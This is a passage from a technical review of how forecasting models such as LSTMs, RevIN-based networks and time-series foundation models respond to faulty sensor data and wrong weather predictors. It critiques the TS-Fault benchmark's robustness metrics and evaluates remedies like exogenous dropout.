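- Step 3: 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.25

The second forecast is the worst because the error reaches it both directly and through the first forecast.

In a nonlinear model that uses one past value, each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the model's response at that point. An error of 10 grows to almost 100 after 24 steps if the slope stays at 1.1, but dies out if it stays at 0.8, as in the autoregression. The slope depends on the forecast value, so a large fault can move the forecast into a range where errors grow, even if small errors normally die out.

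Recursion also spreads errors from outside predictors. Suppose a bad temperature reading adds 100 MW to the first hour's forecast, and the model gives the previous hour's demand a coefficient of 0.8. The second hour's forecast is then 80 MW too high even if its own temperature input is correct.

Many recent neural networks forecast all horizons at once, so the error from a bad reading cannot build up from step to step. The reading reaches each horizon through separate weights, but it can still affect all 24 hours because every forecast uses the same input window.

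### Why trees and recurrent networks level off

A regression tree sorts each case by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 33 degrees. Its forecast is the average outcome of the training cases that gave the same answers. If 33 is the highest temperature in any of the tree's questions, readings of 34, 64.4 and 1,000 degrees all lead to the same forecast when the other inputs are the same. If average demand is 4,100 MW in the group for 18 degrees and 4,900 MW in the hottest group, the switch to Fahrenheit adds 800 MW to the forecast, compared with 2,320 MW in the linear model. Random forests and boosted trees level off in the same way, because they average or add up the forecasts of many such trees.

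Within the range of the training data, a tree can be more sensitive than a linear model. If a tree splits the data at 20 degrees, and the forecasts for the two groups differ by 150 MW, an error of 0.2 degrees can move the forecast by 150 MW. The linear model's forecast would move by 10 MW. Combining many trees makes these jumps smaller.

The protection also disappears if the forecaster trains the trees on the *change* in demand and adds the latest reading back afterwards, a common way to handle trends. Any error in that reading is then added to the forecast in full.

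Recurrent networks level off for a different reason. They read the window one step at a time and update a set of internal numbers called the hidden state. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update for each number is

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × tanh(a).

Here a is a weighted sum based on the current reading and the old state, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from them. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. It turns 1 into 0.76, 3 into 0.995 and 30 into 1.000, so an increase from 3 to 30 has almost no effect. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a more complicated update, but it also passes its memory through tanh before using it. If the last layer is an ordinary weighted sum of the hidden state, the forecast has a fixed maximum and minimum however extreme the input.

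The GRU formula has the same form as exponential smoothing, with z as the weight. If z stays at 0.3, a direct change to the state shrinks to about 3 percent of its original size after ten clean readings, ignoring any effect on later values of a and z. But an extreme reading can also push z close to 1, which replaces almost all of the old state. The forecast stays within its limits, but the network loses the information from earlier in the window.

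The results in *TS-Fault* fit this account. Zhao and colleagues tested five severities and found that average error for the LSTM and GRU was about the same at the strongest as at the mildest, while it rose at least eightfold for every other model. They attribute the stable error to smoothing in the hidden state. The limits imposed by tanh would also keep the error stable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

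### Normalizing each window

Many recent forecasters put their network inside reversible instance normalization, or RevIN. *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as almost universal in modern designs, including PatchTST. *FreqLite* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the window.
2. Subtract m from every reading and divide by s.
3. Run the network on the result.
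4. Multiply the network's output by s and add m.

RevIN can also apply a learned scale and offset after step 2, which it reverses before step 4. If g stands for the network together with this optional adjustment, the forecast is

ŷ = m + s × g((x − m)/s).

A constant offset in the target's history, like the one from the miscalibrated meter earlier, passes straight into the forecast. So does a change of units. If the demand feed switches from megawatts to kilowatts for the whole window, the forecast comes out a thousand times too large. The network receives the same input with or without the fault, so extra training could not teach it to correct the fault.

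For an outside predictor, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the model normalizes past temperatures in the same way and uses no other temperatures. A window entirely in Fahrenheit then gives the same normalized values as one in Celsius, and because step 4 applies only to demand, the forecast doesn't change. But the network also can't distinguish a mild week from a hot one with the same pattern of ups and downs. If the feed switches units halfway through the window, normalization no longer protects the forecast, because the normalized temperatures contain a large false step.

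A single spike has a less obvious effect. Take a window of n readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replace a reading at the mean with a spike of k standard deviations. The new mean is k/n, and the new standard deviation is

√(1 + (k²/n)(1 − 1/n)).

A spike of 7.5 in a window of 96 readings raises the mean to 0.08 and the standard deviation to about 1.26. Step 2 therefore shrinks all the normal readings by about a fifth, and step 4 enlarges the network's output by about a quarter. In a purely linear network without a constant term, these two changes cancel out, leaving only the shift in the mean and the network's direct response to the spike. In other networks, they may not cancel out.

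Suppose the window's standard deviation is 500 MW without the spike, and the network outputs 1.5 for the evening peak with or without it. On clean data, the forecast is 750 MW above the window's mean. The spike raises the standard deviation to 628 MW and the mean by 39 MW, so the forecast is 982 MW above the original mean, or 232 MW too high. If the network outputs −1.5 for the following night, that forecast is 154 MW too low, so one bad reading exaggerates the whole daily cycle.

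Normalization limits the size of the spike that reaches the network, since no reading in a window of 96 can be more than 9.75 standard deviations from the mean. The forecast can still grow without limit, because step 4 multiplies the network's output by a number that increases with the spike, while the network's input approaches a fixed pattern of one high value and 95 nearly equal ones. An LSTM inside RevIN therefore has no fixed maximum forecast, although it would have one on its own.

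Using the median and a median-based measure of spread would help with isolated spikes, because spikes hardly affect either. *NoRIN* cites an analysis in which this change avoided catastrophic failure on data with many extreme values. The change wouldn't help with a constant offset, because the median shifts by the same amount as the mean.

*FreqLite* proposes a variant that adds a learned share of the difference between the averages of the window's second and first halves. This term could help the forecast follow a real rise in demand, but it can also add to the error if a faulty meter reads too high throughout the second half. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) found several components of the standard RevIN design redundant or even detrimental. Windmann and colleagues found in fault tests that RevIN increased degradation on three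 datasets.

### Does a stronger fault always do more harm?

Forecast error usually rises with the severity of the anomaly. *EIDOS* (2026), which introduces a competing foundation model, added random noise to the inputs of the pretrained models Chronos-2 and Moirai2. Their error grew with the noise. At the strongest setting, with noise at 0.8 times each series' standard deviation, it was more than 50 percent higher than on clean inputs. When sudden impulses replaced the steady noise, their error more than doubled.

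Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation*, found a different pattern. They generated artificial series with trends and cycles, then added a mixture of random noise, extreme values and gaps at five levels. They scored the forecasts against the clean future. The table gives the MSE of three of their models, averaged over four horizons:

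| Noise level | Informer | PatchTST | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.542 | 0.450 |
| 0.3 | 0.978 | 0.571 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.936 | 0.573 | 0.431 |
| 0.7 | 0.841 | 0.571 | 0.411 |
| 0.9 | 0.828 | 0.552 | 0.409 |

Informer's error rose by about 1 percent to a peak at a noise level of 0.3, then fell by 15 percent. PatchTST's error peaked in the middle of the noise range, and Crossformer's fell throughout. Informer's initial rise could easily be chance, but the later fall is less likely to be.

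However, Zhong and colleagues trained these models on the corrupted windows, rather than training them on clean data and then freezing them. *DropoutTS* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same results for these models, suggests that extreme noise added variety to the training data and kept the models from overfitting. A frozen model cannot benefit in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that one would improve with noisier inputs.

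Other factors might make a frozen model's error fall as severity rises. A filter may reject a large fault and let a smaller one through, as with the thermometer errors of 40 and 10 degrees. The harm from a timing fault can rise and fall as the delay grows. If a logging fault delays demand readings by 12 hours, night-time values appear in the daytime slots. A 24-hour delay puts every reading at the right time of day, so it may do less harm despite being twice as long.

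A fault can also offset a bias the model already has. If forecasts are 100 MW too low on average, a fault that raises them all by 100 MW improves the MSE, but one that raises them all by 300 MW makes it worse. For these reasons, testing only the strongest fault can miss the most harmful one. If the curve falls, the tester can check which values reached the model after filtering and whether the model's forecasts from clean data were biased.

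### Ignoring the fault or ignoring the input

A flat curve may mean that a model copes well with faults, or that it makes little use of the input. *TS-Fault* includes a forecast that repeats the latest value. It uses only one reading, so a fault anywhere else in the window cannot affect it, and its median increase in error was 0 percent under two of the four fault types. Under the other two, its median error rose more than twentyfold. It also had the highest error on clean data of all 21 models (an MSE of 1.238, against 0.449 for the best).

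To tell the two cases apart, the tester can replace the temperature history in each window with one from a randomly chosen day, keeping everything else the same. If the error barely rises, the model resists thermometer faults only because it makes little use of temperature. The tester can also compare how far the forecast moves under a false 10-degree rise with how far it moves between otherwise similar days that really differed by 10 degrees. A good model's forecast would move little under the false rise and by the right amount between the real days.

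The linear model with one thermometer cannot distinguish a 10-degree sensor error from 10 degrees of real warming, because it adds 500 MW either way. It needs a second source of information, such as more thermometers. If it uses the average of three and one reads 10 degrees too high, the forecast rises by 167 MW, while 10 degrees of real warming still adds 500 MW. If it uses the median instead, the single fault has almost no effect as long as the other two agree, and the response to real warming is unchanged. But if all three report through the feed that switched to Fahrenheit, the median is 64.4 and the forecast is again 2,320 MW too high.

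## Are the most accurate forecasters the most fragile?

People usually choose a forecasting model by its error on clean held-out data. That would be a poor method if faults did the most harm to the models with the lowest clean error. *TS-Fault*, a June 2026 benchmark of 21 models, seems to show this pattern, with a correlation of −0.544 between the rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness. How much this figure means depends on which faults the benchmark tests and how it measures robustness.

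### Why inject events instead of noise?

Zhao and colleagues make the fullest case for testing with faults modelled on real failures in a position paper published in October 2026. They argue that most robustness tests add random noise to each reading, delete readings at random, or search for small harmful changes within a fixed limit. These tests lack the structure of real failures, which build up, peak and fade. A real fault can also break the usual relationship between two series or spread from one sensor to others, and data often go missing just as the system itself changes.

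The linear demand model from earlier shows why the structure of input errors matters. It adds 20 MW for each degree in the average temperature of the past 24 hours. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. These errors largely cancel out, so the average is typically wrong by about 5/√24, or 1 degree, and the forecast moves by about 20 MW. If the thermometer instead reads 5 degrees too high all day, the average is wrong by 5 degrees and the forecast moves by 100 MW. The individual errors are about as large in both cases, so a test with random noise would badly understate the harm from a lasting fault.

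Zhao and colleagues want each fault to have settings that an expert in the field would recognise, such as a sensor's failure rate. The settings should also combine into compound faults, describe a mechanism rather than a statistical summary, and make the test harder in a predictable way.

The paper overstates the gap when it presents testing with deliberately built, structured faults as having no established method. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) had already tested nine types of model on drifting sensors, stuck sensors, missing stretches of data and seven other disturbances, all at rising severity. However, they did not include faults that spread between sensors, which are one of the things Zhao and colleagues ask for.

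Zhao and colleagues doubt that larger foundation models will solve the problem, even if their training data eventually includes many more storms and lockdowns, because the next disaster will differ from past ones. They add that a good forecast of a past storm wouldn't show whether the model had learned how storms affect demand or had memorised the record. The risk of memorisation is a good reason to keep testing. Whether larger models will cope with new kinds of event is an empirical question, and the paper includes no experiment on it.

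Another objection is that invented faults are less realistic than documented incidents. *TS-Fault* argues that such incidents are too rare to test on, and that a test is valid if it preserves the structure of real failures. Developers of self-driving cars already rely on generated scenarios for this reason. But someone still has to show that the invented faults preserve that structure. *TS-Fault* models its faults on documented failures and leaves large-scale field validation to future work.

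The last objection is that developers will tune their models to any published benchmark settings. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping some combinations of settings secret, and argue that hiding all the settings would only conceal the tuning, not prevent it. Secret combinations would catch a developer who had tuned to particular values, but would be less useful against one who had prepared for the published types of fault, since every secret combination would consist of those types.

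### How TS-Fault damages the data

The benchmark uses six public datasets. Four each contain 7 series from electricity transformers, one contains the electricity use of 321 customers, and one contains 21 weather measurements. Each model receives 336 past readings and forecasts the next 96.

To decide where in the window to put a fault, Zhao and colleagues score each candidate stretch by a weighted sum of four quantities:

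- Change: they fit a simple predictor to each half of the stretch and measure how badly it predicts the other half.
- Cycle: how close the stretch is to a peak or trough of the main cycle.
- Volatility: how much fine-scale movement the stretch contains, relative to its typical spread.
- Influence: how far a reference model's forecast moves when they hide the stretch.

They then pick at random from the highest-scoring stretches. The weights depend on the type of fault, so sudden shocks tend to land on volatile and influential stretches, while regime changes tend to land near existing change points. The influence score comes from one reference model, so models that resemble it may lose more accuracy than others.

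There are four types of fault, which the paper calls modes. A *time-warped shock* adds a spike, a fading burst or a brief shift to the data, then moves or stretches it in time. This imitates a buffer delaying a sensor's readings.

A *dependency fracture* adds a common event to series that normally move together, but gives some of them the wrong delay, size or direction. Each series still looks plausible by itself.

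A *regime change with missing data* alters the trend, the seasonal pattern and the remaining noise from some point τ near the end of the window. The trend T becomes

new trend at time t = T + Δb + Δβ × (t − τ),

where Δb is a jump in level and Δβ is a change in slope. The switch is gradual. The operator also deletes blocks of readings, mostly around the switch, and fills the gaps.

A *cascading failure* starts at the sensors that best predict the others. These sensors drift, stick, saturate or round too coarsely, and a delayed, fading share of their error passes to the series that depend on them. Where this share is large, readings also go missing.

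Each fault type has five severities, which gives 120 combinations of dataset, fault and severity, with 20 windows in each. The models range from one that repeats the last value to three foundation models, for which the paper cites the 2024 versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. Zhao and colleagues used the foundation models as released and trained the neural networks the same way, with at most ten passes through the data. In every test, the true outcome is the one originally recorded.

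| Fault | Median rise in error | Correlation between clean and faulted rankings | Cases where error rose at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0.925 | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0.952 | 0 |
| Regime change with missing data | about 18,000% | 0.032 | 537 of 625 |
| Cascading failure | about 1,400% | 0.055 | 347 of 625 |

All 884 tenfold failures therefore come from regime changes and cascades. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean data is a good guide to how a model handles shocks and fractures, but nearly useless for regime changes and cascades.

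The reassuring half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A fault that raises error by 0.1 percent can hardly change the ranking, so a correlation of 0.952 is almost guaranteed. Some models, such as PatchTST and DLinear, also forecast each series from its own history alone, so a broken relationship between series cannot affect their forecasts. The experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a fault large enough to raise error substantially.

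### Where the −0.544 comes from

The overall correlation is −0.544, even though none of the four correlations in the table is negative, because it uses a different measure. The single-fault correlations are between clean error and faulted error. The overall correlation is between clean error and the median *percentage increase* in error, which is biased against accurate models, as described earlier.

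The choice matters a great deal. Here are nine of the 21 models, with their ranks by each measure:

| Model | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Clean rank | Rank by faulted MSE | Rank by median percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 11 | 21 | 17 |
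| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.389 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeat last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 21 | 18 | 4 |

When all 21 models are ranked by faulted MSE, the correlation with clean accuracy is +0.05. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking differs from theirs, but say both show that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness. That is true, but a correlation near zero doesn't mean that more accurate models do worse on faulted data.

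The median is also a problem because half of the 120 combinations involve shocks or fractures, which do almost no harm, and the other half involve regime changes or cascades, which often do enormous harm. The median therefore tends to fall near the boundary between the two halves, where it reflects the worst mild cases and the mildest severe ones. This probably explains why repeating the last value ranks fourth for robustness even though regime changes raise its error by a median of 27,400 percent. It would also explain why TCN, a convolutional network, ranks above the LSTM even though regime changes raise TCN's error by a median of 900 percent and the LSTM's by 9 percent.

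Some of the 21 models are also closely related, so their results are not all independent. Without the three foundation models, the GRU, the LSTM and TCN, the correlation between clean and faulted MSE among the remaining 15 is about +0.4. Among these more ordinary models, those that were more accurate on clean data also tended to be more accurate under faults.

Dividing by clean error also affects Zhao and colleagues' claim that datasets with many series amplify faults. They base it on TimesFM's degradation ratio, which was 2,090 on the 321 electricity customers and 334 on one of the transformer datasets with 7 series. The ratio was higher on the customer data because the clean error there was only about 0.10, compared with 0.70 on the transformer data. The faulted MSE was slightly lower on the customer data, at 214 against 234.

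### Should a model follow an apparent change?

The regime-change fault alters the end of the input window but keeps the original future as the right answer, so the scoring penalises a model that follows the apparent change.

This is a fair test of a faulty meter. But the paper motivates the fault with a power grid going into emergency operation, and the test suits that case poorly because the grid's behaviour really changes, so its future would change too. Cascades have a similar problem, since the paper describes the fault as altering the true state of downstream systems but keeps their original future. The later position paper's framework is more flexible because it keeps the original outcome only when a fault affects the input alone.

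A model that adapts well to real changes would score badly on the regime-change fault in *TS-Fault*, even though researchers want models to adapt. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, say that a model should detect a change, give less weight to older evidence and adapt. They found that giving pretrained models information about when a change occurs improved forecasts of infectious disease, and of financial volatility around US central bank announcements.

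Still, the scoring doesn't fully explain the weakness of foundation models. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, avoided the mismatch by altering the process that generates a series instead of altering the readings. They gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, newer versions of two of the benchmark's models, artificial series of 200 steps and checked whether the forecasts for the next 200 steps had the same pattern. Both models could reproduce steady trends and regular oscillations, but they failed suddenly on series whose trend switched between rising and falling at fixed intervals.

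Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, or how strongly each value depends on the one before. A model with this bias might carry a false level in the input data too far into the future. However, a good forecast of a noisy series is smoother than the series, which makes it look more persistent, so the measure may exaggerate the bias. The study compares only two models, so it can't show whether accurate models are more fragile than inaccurate ones.

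The cash-machine experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues allows a small comparison of that kind, with an outcome that changes along with the input. Of their six models, TimesNet and iTransformer had the lowest MAE on clean data (0.232 and 0.237) but the highest when the injected bump continued into the future (0.369 and 0.359). Informer ranked fifth on clean data (0.275) and first under the continuing bump (0.301). The rank correlation between clean error and error under the continuing bump is −0.83. It is calculated from the errors themselves, so dividing by clean error cannot explain it. When the bump affected only the input, the ranking did not reverse, and iTransformer had the lowest error. The reversal is the best support in these studies for the idea that accurate models are fragile, but it comes from six models and one shape of bump.

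### How extreme are these faults?

The forecast that repeats the last value is a useful gauge of the damage, because its error depends only on how far the last reading is from the outcome. In *TS-Fault*, its MSE rises from 1.24 to 129.5. That average includes the shocks and fractures, which barely affect it. For regime changes and cascades alone, the MSE must be about

(4 × 129.5 − 2 × 1.24) / 2 ≈ 258.

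The square root is 16, so if the benchmark measures errors in standard deviations of the training data, as is usual for these datasets, the last reading is typically about 16 standard deviations from the outcome. The same calculation gives about 5 at the mildest severity and 24 at the strongest.

If a city's demand averages 4,000 MW with a standard deviation of 500 MW, an error of 16 standard deviations is 8,000 MW. When demand is average, the reading would be either 12,000 MW or −4,000 MW. The formula for the trend suggests that readings get this far out because the error from a false slope grows over time. An extra 0.2 standard deviations per hour adds up to 16 after 80 hours.

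A simple range check would catch many such readings before they reached the model, but the published test protocol doesn't include one. Suppose a check rejected readings more than four standard deviations from the mean and repeated the last accepted value. The early part of the false trend would still get through, so the model could receive a false rise of up to four standard deviations. That is enough to spoil a forecast, but the squared error from repeating the last value would be closer to 16 than to 258.

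The foundation models did worse than repeating the last value, with faulted MSEs between 153 and 166. One likely reason is that they continued the false trend. Their degradation ratios make the gap look much larger than it is. TimesFM's ratio is five times that of the last-value forecast (555 against 106), but its faulted MSE is only 26 percent higher.

At the other extreme, the LSTM's error rises only from 0.733 to 0.780, which may reflect saturation more than any ability to detect a fault. Its clean error is 63 percent higher than that of N-BEATS. On standardised data, always forecasting the training average gives an MSE of about 1 if the test period has the same mean and spread as the training data. An LSTM that scores 0.733 may therefore be making little use of its input, and the short shared training recipe may be part of the reason.

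Even so, this stability would be valuable if such faults reached the model. By the overall-error formula from earlier, the LSTM beats N-BEATS once about 1.3 percent of inputs have faults like the benchmark's, and it beats TimesFM once about 0.13 percent do. For an operator without a range check, Zhao and colleagues are right that choosing a model only by its error on clean data could be a serious mistake. For an operator with a good filter, the faults would have to be much more common to justify the LSTM.

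### Do the summary claims match the results?

N-BEATS ranks seventh of 21 on Zhao and colleagues' own robustness measure and fourth by faulted MSE, although they write that the leaders on clean data, including N-BEATS, fall to the bottom of the robustness ranking. N-BEATS is hardly robust, since its faulted MSE of 21.59 is far too high for a useful forecast, but most of the models that were less accurate on clean data did worse.

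They also write that the three foundation models combine the best clean accuracy with the worst values in every robustness column. On clean data, TimesFM ranks second by MSE and first by MAE, Chronos eleventh and fifth, and Moirai thirteenth and eleventh. The three models do have the highest average errors on faulted data and the largest absolute increases in error, so dividing by a small clean error doesn't explain their poor results. But Moirai is tenth in the paper's robustness ranking, and time-warped shocks degraded several other models more.

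Models' clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. N-BEATS ranks first on average because its clean error on the transformer datasets is about half that of most rivals. On the 321 electricity customers, its clean MSE is about 1.4 (its faulted error divided by its degradation ratio), compared with about 0.10 for TimesFM, so a company forecasting customer demand would not consider N-BEATS the most accurate model.

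### Is accuracy itself the cause?

The 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues seems at first to confirm the pattern independently. They tuned each type of model separately on six datasets, training more than 10,000 models in total. DLinear, a simple linear model, had the lowest test error and the worst robustness score. The LSTM had the best robustness score but ranked eighth of nine on test error. Across the nine types of model, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.58, close to the figure in *TS-Fault*.

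However, this score is also relative to clean error. For each disturbance, Windmann and colleagues divide clean error by disturbed error and average the result over severities. They then multiply the averages for all the disturbances, so 1 means no harm. DLinear scored 0.275 and the LSTM 0.641. If ten disturbances had contributed equally to DLinear's score, each would have raised its error by only about 14 percent, from 0.259 to roughly 0.29, still far below the LSTM's clean error of 0.502. If one disturbance had done all the harm, the error under it would be about 0.94 for DLinear and 0.78 for the LSTM. An operator therefore can't tell which model to prefer from the overall scores alone. The least accurate model, Mamba, was fourth in robustness, so low accuracy didn't guarantee stability either. The pattern was less consistent in the group's 2026 sensor-fault benchmark, where one model had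 both the lowest clean error and the lowest worst-fault error on one dataset.

Where the more accurate models are also more fragile, a shared design feature may be responsible. One candidate is RevIN, the window normalization described earlier. *NoRIN* notes that both PatchTST and iTransformer use it.

In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) added this feature to DLinear and changed nothing else. On one dataset, it reduced the MSE of 720-step forecasts from 0.340 to 0.222. But on electricity data with extreme outliers, it raised the MSE of 96-step forecasts from 13.3 to 104.0, and the MAE from 0.40 to 0.78. A version that used the median and a median-based spread kept the MSE at 12.9. The outliers were already in the data, so this wasn't a test with injected faults.

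Window rescaling can't be the whole explanation, though. DLinear normally works without it and still had a faulted MSE of 66.9 in *TS-Fault*.

Accurate models do not generally have the highest errors under faults, although the headline correlation suggests they do. When large false changes reach a model unfiltered, its accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its error on faulted data, and the 2024 foundation models did especially badly. But some inaccurate models failed just as severely, and N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, did better than most under faults. Someone choosing between models can compare their errors on clean and faulted data, with the filter they will use in service.

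## What happens when an outside predictor, such as a weather forecast, is wrong?

When an outside predictor is faulty, the operator can also forecast from the target's history alone. A demand model with a faulty weather feed may still beat a model with no weather data, or it may do much worse. Comparing the first model's errors on clean and faulty weather data can't show which.

### Past and future-known predictors

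A past-only predictor, such as a thermometer reading, has values only up to the moment of the forecast. A future-known predictor also has values for the hours ahead. The calendar is strictly future-known, because everyone knows in advance which days are holidays. Most other future-known predictors are themselves forecasts. For example, the demand model uses the weather service's temperature forecast for the next 24 hours, which can be wrong even when every sensor and data feed works.

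A temperature forecast made at noon on Monday for Tuesday afternoon may differ from Monday evening's update and from the reading on Tuesday. *SLiDE* (Pütz, Glavas and colleagues, 2026) makes these differences explicit by giving each future value two time labels, one for when the forecaster obtained it and one for the hour it describes.

Even small errors in a weather forecast matter for a power grid. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) forecasts French electricity demand from several weather forecasts, and the differences between three of them have standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74°C. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that each degree Fahrenheit above 75 adds roughly 340 to 480 MW to the evening peak in the Chicago utility zone. At those temperatures, an error of a third of a degree Fahrenheit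 would shift the predicted peak by over 100 MW.

Many experiments avoid weather forecast errors by giving the model the recorded weather as if it were a perfect forecast. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) does this in its main benchmark and uses retrospective weather predictions in a separate analysis. For a stress test, archived forecasts are the better baseline input before anomalies are injected, because no operator could match an error rate that depends on knowing the future weather.

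The effect of an error also depends on which values the tester damages. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) gave Chronos-2 an outside predictor that was an exact copy of the target. The forecasts were nearly perfect when the copy included future values, but the model failed to use the same information when it came from a past-only predictor that ran ahead of the target. Damaging only the predictor's past values might therefore do such a model little harm, because it makes little use of them.

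### The error without outside predictors

The natural yardstick is the error of a model that ignores outside predictors altogether. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, report all their main results relative to it:

difference from yardstick = (MSE − yardstick MSE) / yardstick MSE × 100%

A positive result means that the operator would have done better with the history-only model.

The linear demand model adds 50 MW per degree. If the temperature typically differs from the seasonal average by 4 degrees, assuming average weather typically causes an error of 200 MW. Using a weather forecast that is typically wrong by 1 degree reduces this error to 50 MW. The two methods are equally accurate when the forecast is typically wrong by 4 degrees, and assuming average weather is more accurate when the forecast is worse than that.

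### How much harm do wrong predictors do?

Most forecasting methods with outside predictors assume that these are reliable and correctly aligned in time, as *FTimeXer* (2026) points out. In July 2026, Hu and Ai tested what happens when they aren't. They used data from three domains:

- hourly electricity prices in five markets
- the daily water level of a Chilean reservoir, with rainfall and inflow as predictors
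- readings every ten minutes from a German weather station, with 20 other measurements as predictors

The predictors for price are next-day forecasts of electricity demand and generation. Hu and Ai also list day-ahead auction prices as a predictor, but Pütz and colleagues, who use the same benchmark, describe those prices as the target. In the other two domains, the models received recorded future values as perfect forecasts.

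Hu and Ai trained each model with five random seeds to forecast the next 24 steps from the past 168. They injected one of three faults into the past and future values of every outside predictor and left the target's history intact. The first fault was random noise with the same standard deviation as the predictor. The second shifted the predictors by a random 3 to 24 steps. The third set them all to zero, their training average after standardisation, to imitate a complete loss of the feed.

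The yardstick was PatchTST, trained on the target's history alone. The table shows how four neural networks that use outside predictors compared with it on electricity prices:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Misaligned | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −27.5% | +32.2% | +24.8% | +23.7% |
| TimeXer | −17.9% | +34.3% | +19.0% | +27.5% |
| iTransformer | +15.5% | +61.9% | +60.8% | +51.9% |
| CrossLinear | +15.5% | +62.3% | +48.5% | +50.7% |

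With noisy predictors, all four models were 32 to 62 percent worse than the yardstick. DAG and TimeXer had clearly beaten it on clean data. The other two were already worse than it on clean data, so the noise caused only part of their deficit. CrossLinear also failed to train properly in two of five runs each for Belgium and France, and Hu and Ai kept those runs in the averages.

The yardstick avoids the bias of the degradation ratio. DAG had a lower error than CrossLinear with and without noise, but the ratio makes DAG look more fragile because noise raised its error by about 82 percent and CrossLinear's by about 41 percent.

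On the reservoir and weather-station data, however, DAG stayed 8 to 19 percent better than the yardstick under all three faults. This held even in the test with every outside predictor missing, when DAG had only the target's history. Its advantage in that test must come from making better use of that history than PatchTST does. DAG trained without outside predictors would be a stricter yardstick.

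The noise is also far heavier than ordinary forecast error. For a temperature series with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, it would mean typical errors of 8 degrees, while the French weather forecasts differ by less than one degree. The experiment is therefore more a test of a broken feed than of a mediocre weather service. Each fault also has only one severity setting, so the results don't show how severe a fault must be to do harm. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a foundation model, has a better design for timing faults. It shifts the demand and generation forecasts in a German price task by a range of lags, and plots the resulting error beside the error without either predictor. A plot like this can show how long a delay must be before using the predictors is worse than dropping them.

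### Blanking predictors during training

Hu and Ai's remedy, exogenous dropout, takes one line of code. At each training step, it selects each outside predictor with a probability of 0.3 and sets all its past and future values to zero. It divides the remaining predictors by 0.7 to keep the expected input the same. After training, the model receives every predictor unaltered.

Blanking predictors during training is meant to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one of them. In the linear example, it would lower the temperature coefficient from 50 to 35 MW per degree. A wrong temperature would then cause less error, but the model would also respond too weakly to correct temperatures, typically missing by 60 MW. A neural network may avoid much of this added error because it can learn to respond differently when a predictor is blank.

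For DAG, the cost on electricity prices was small and the benefit large:

| DAG, compared with yardstick | Clean | Noise | Misaligned | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −27.5% | +32.2% | +24.8% | +23.7% |
| Random blanking | −26.1% | +3.4% | −7.9% | −4.3% |

By these figures, blanking has a net benefit once roughly 5 percent of forecasts have faults like these. Raising the blanking rate to 0.7 brought the result under noise down to −6.2 percent, but the clean result worsened to −21.9 percent.

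The result for missing predictors is the weakest evidence of the three, because the model was also trained with predictors missing. When there are two predictors, training removes both in 9 percent of steps. Training did not include noise or misalignment, so the improvement on those tests is stronger evidence.

Blanking reduced the harm from every fault for every model on electricity prices, though TimeXer, iTransformer and CrossLinear remained worse than the yardstick. It helped less consistently elsewhere. On the weather-station data, it worsened DAG's result under misalignment from −19.3 to −12.8 percent. Hu and Ai's advice to try blanking before adopting a specialised design is still sensible, because blanking takes little effort to test.

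### Why a protective gate stayed open

Other researchers have tried to protect forecasts by changing the model's design. To test that approach, Hu and Ai built BoundEx, which contains a gate that controls the influence of the outside predictors. The network first encodes the target's history, then makes a second version of this encoding that it adjusts using the predictors. It mixes the two according to a gate value g between 0 and 1. Because the last layer is linear, the result is

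forecast = (1 − g) × history-only forecast + g × adjusted forecast.

If g is 0, the outside predictors have no effect, however wrong they are. Otherwise, they can move the forecast by only a fraction g of the gap between the two forecasts. Hu and Ai prove a bound on this movement that is proportional to g.

The bound sets no fixed limit, as they acknowledge, because nothing limits the adjusted forecast. Suppose the history-only forecast is 4,000 MW, the adjusted forecast is 5,000 MW and g is 0.6. The final forecast is 4,600 MW. If a fault pushes the adjusted forecast to 14,000 MW and g stays at 0.6, the final forecast is 10,000 MW. The history-only forecast in the formula is also not the yardstick, because it comes from inside BoundEx. Training scores only the final forecast, so the history-only forecast could be poor even with the gate fully closed.

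The gate did not close when the predictors went wrong, although the design depends on it doing so. On electricity prices, in the version trained with blanking, the gate value g averaged 0.73 on clean data, 0.66 under noise, 0.73 under misalignment and 0.60 with every predictor missing. On the reservoir data, g rose slightly under noise, from 0.35 to 0.39.

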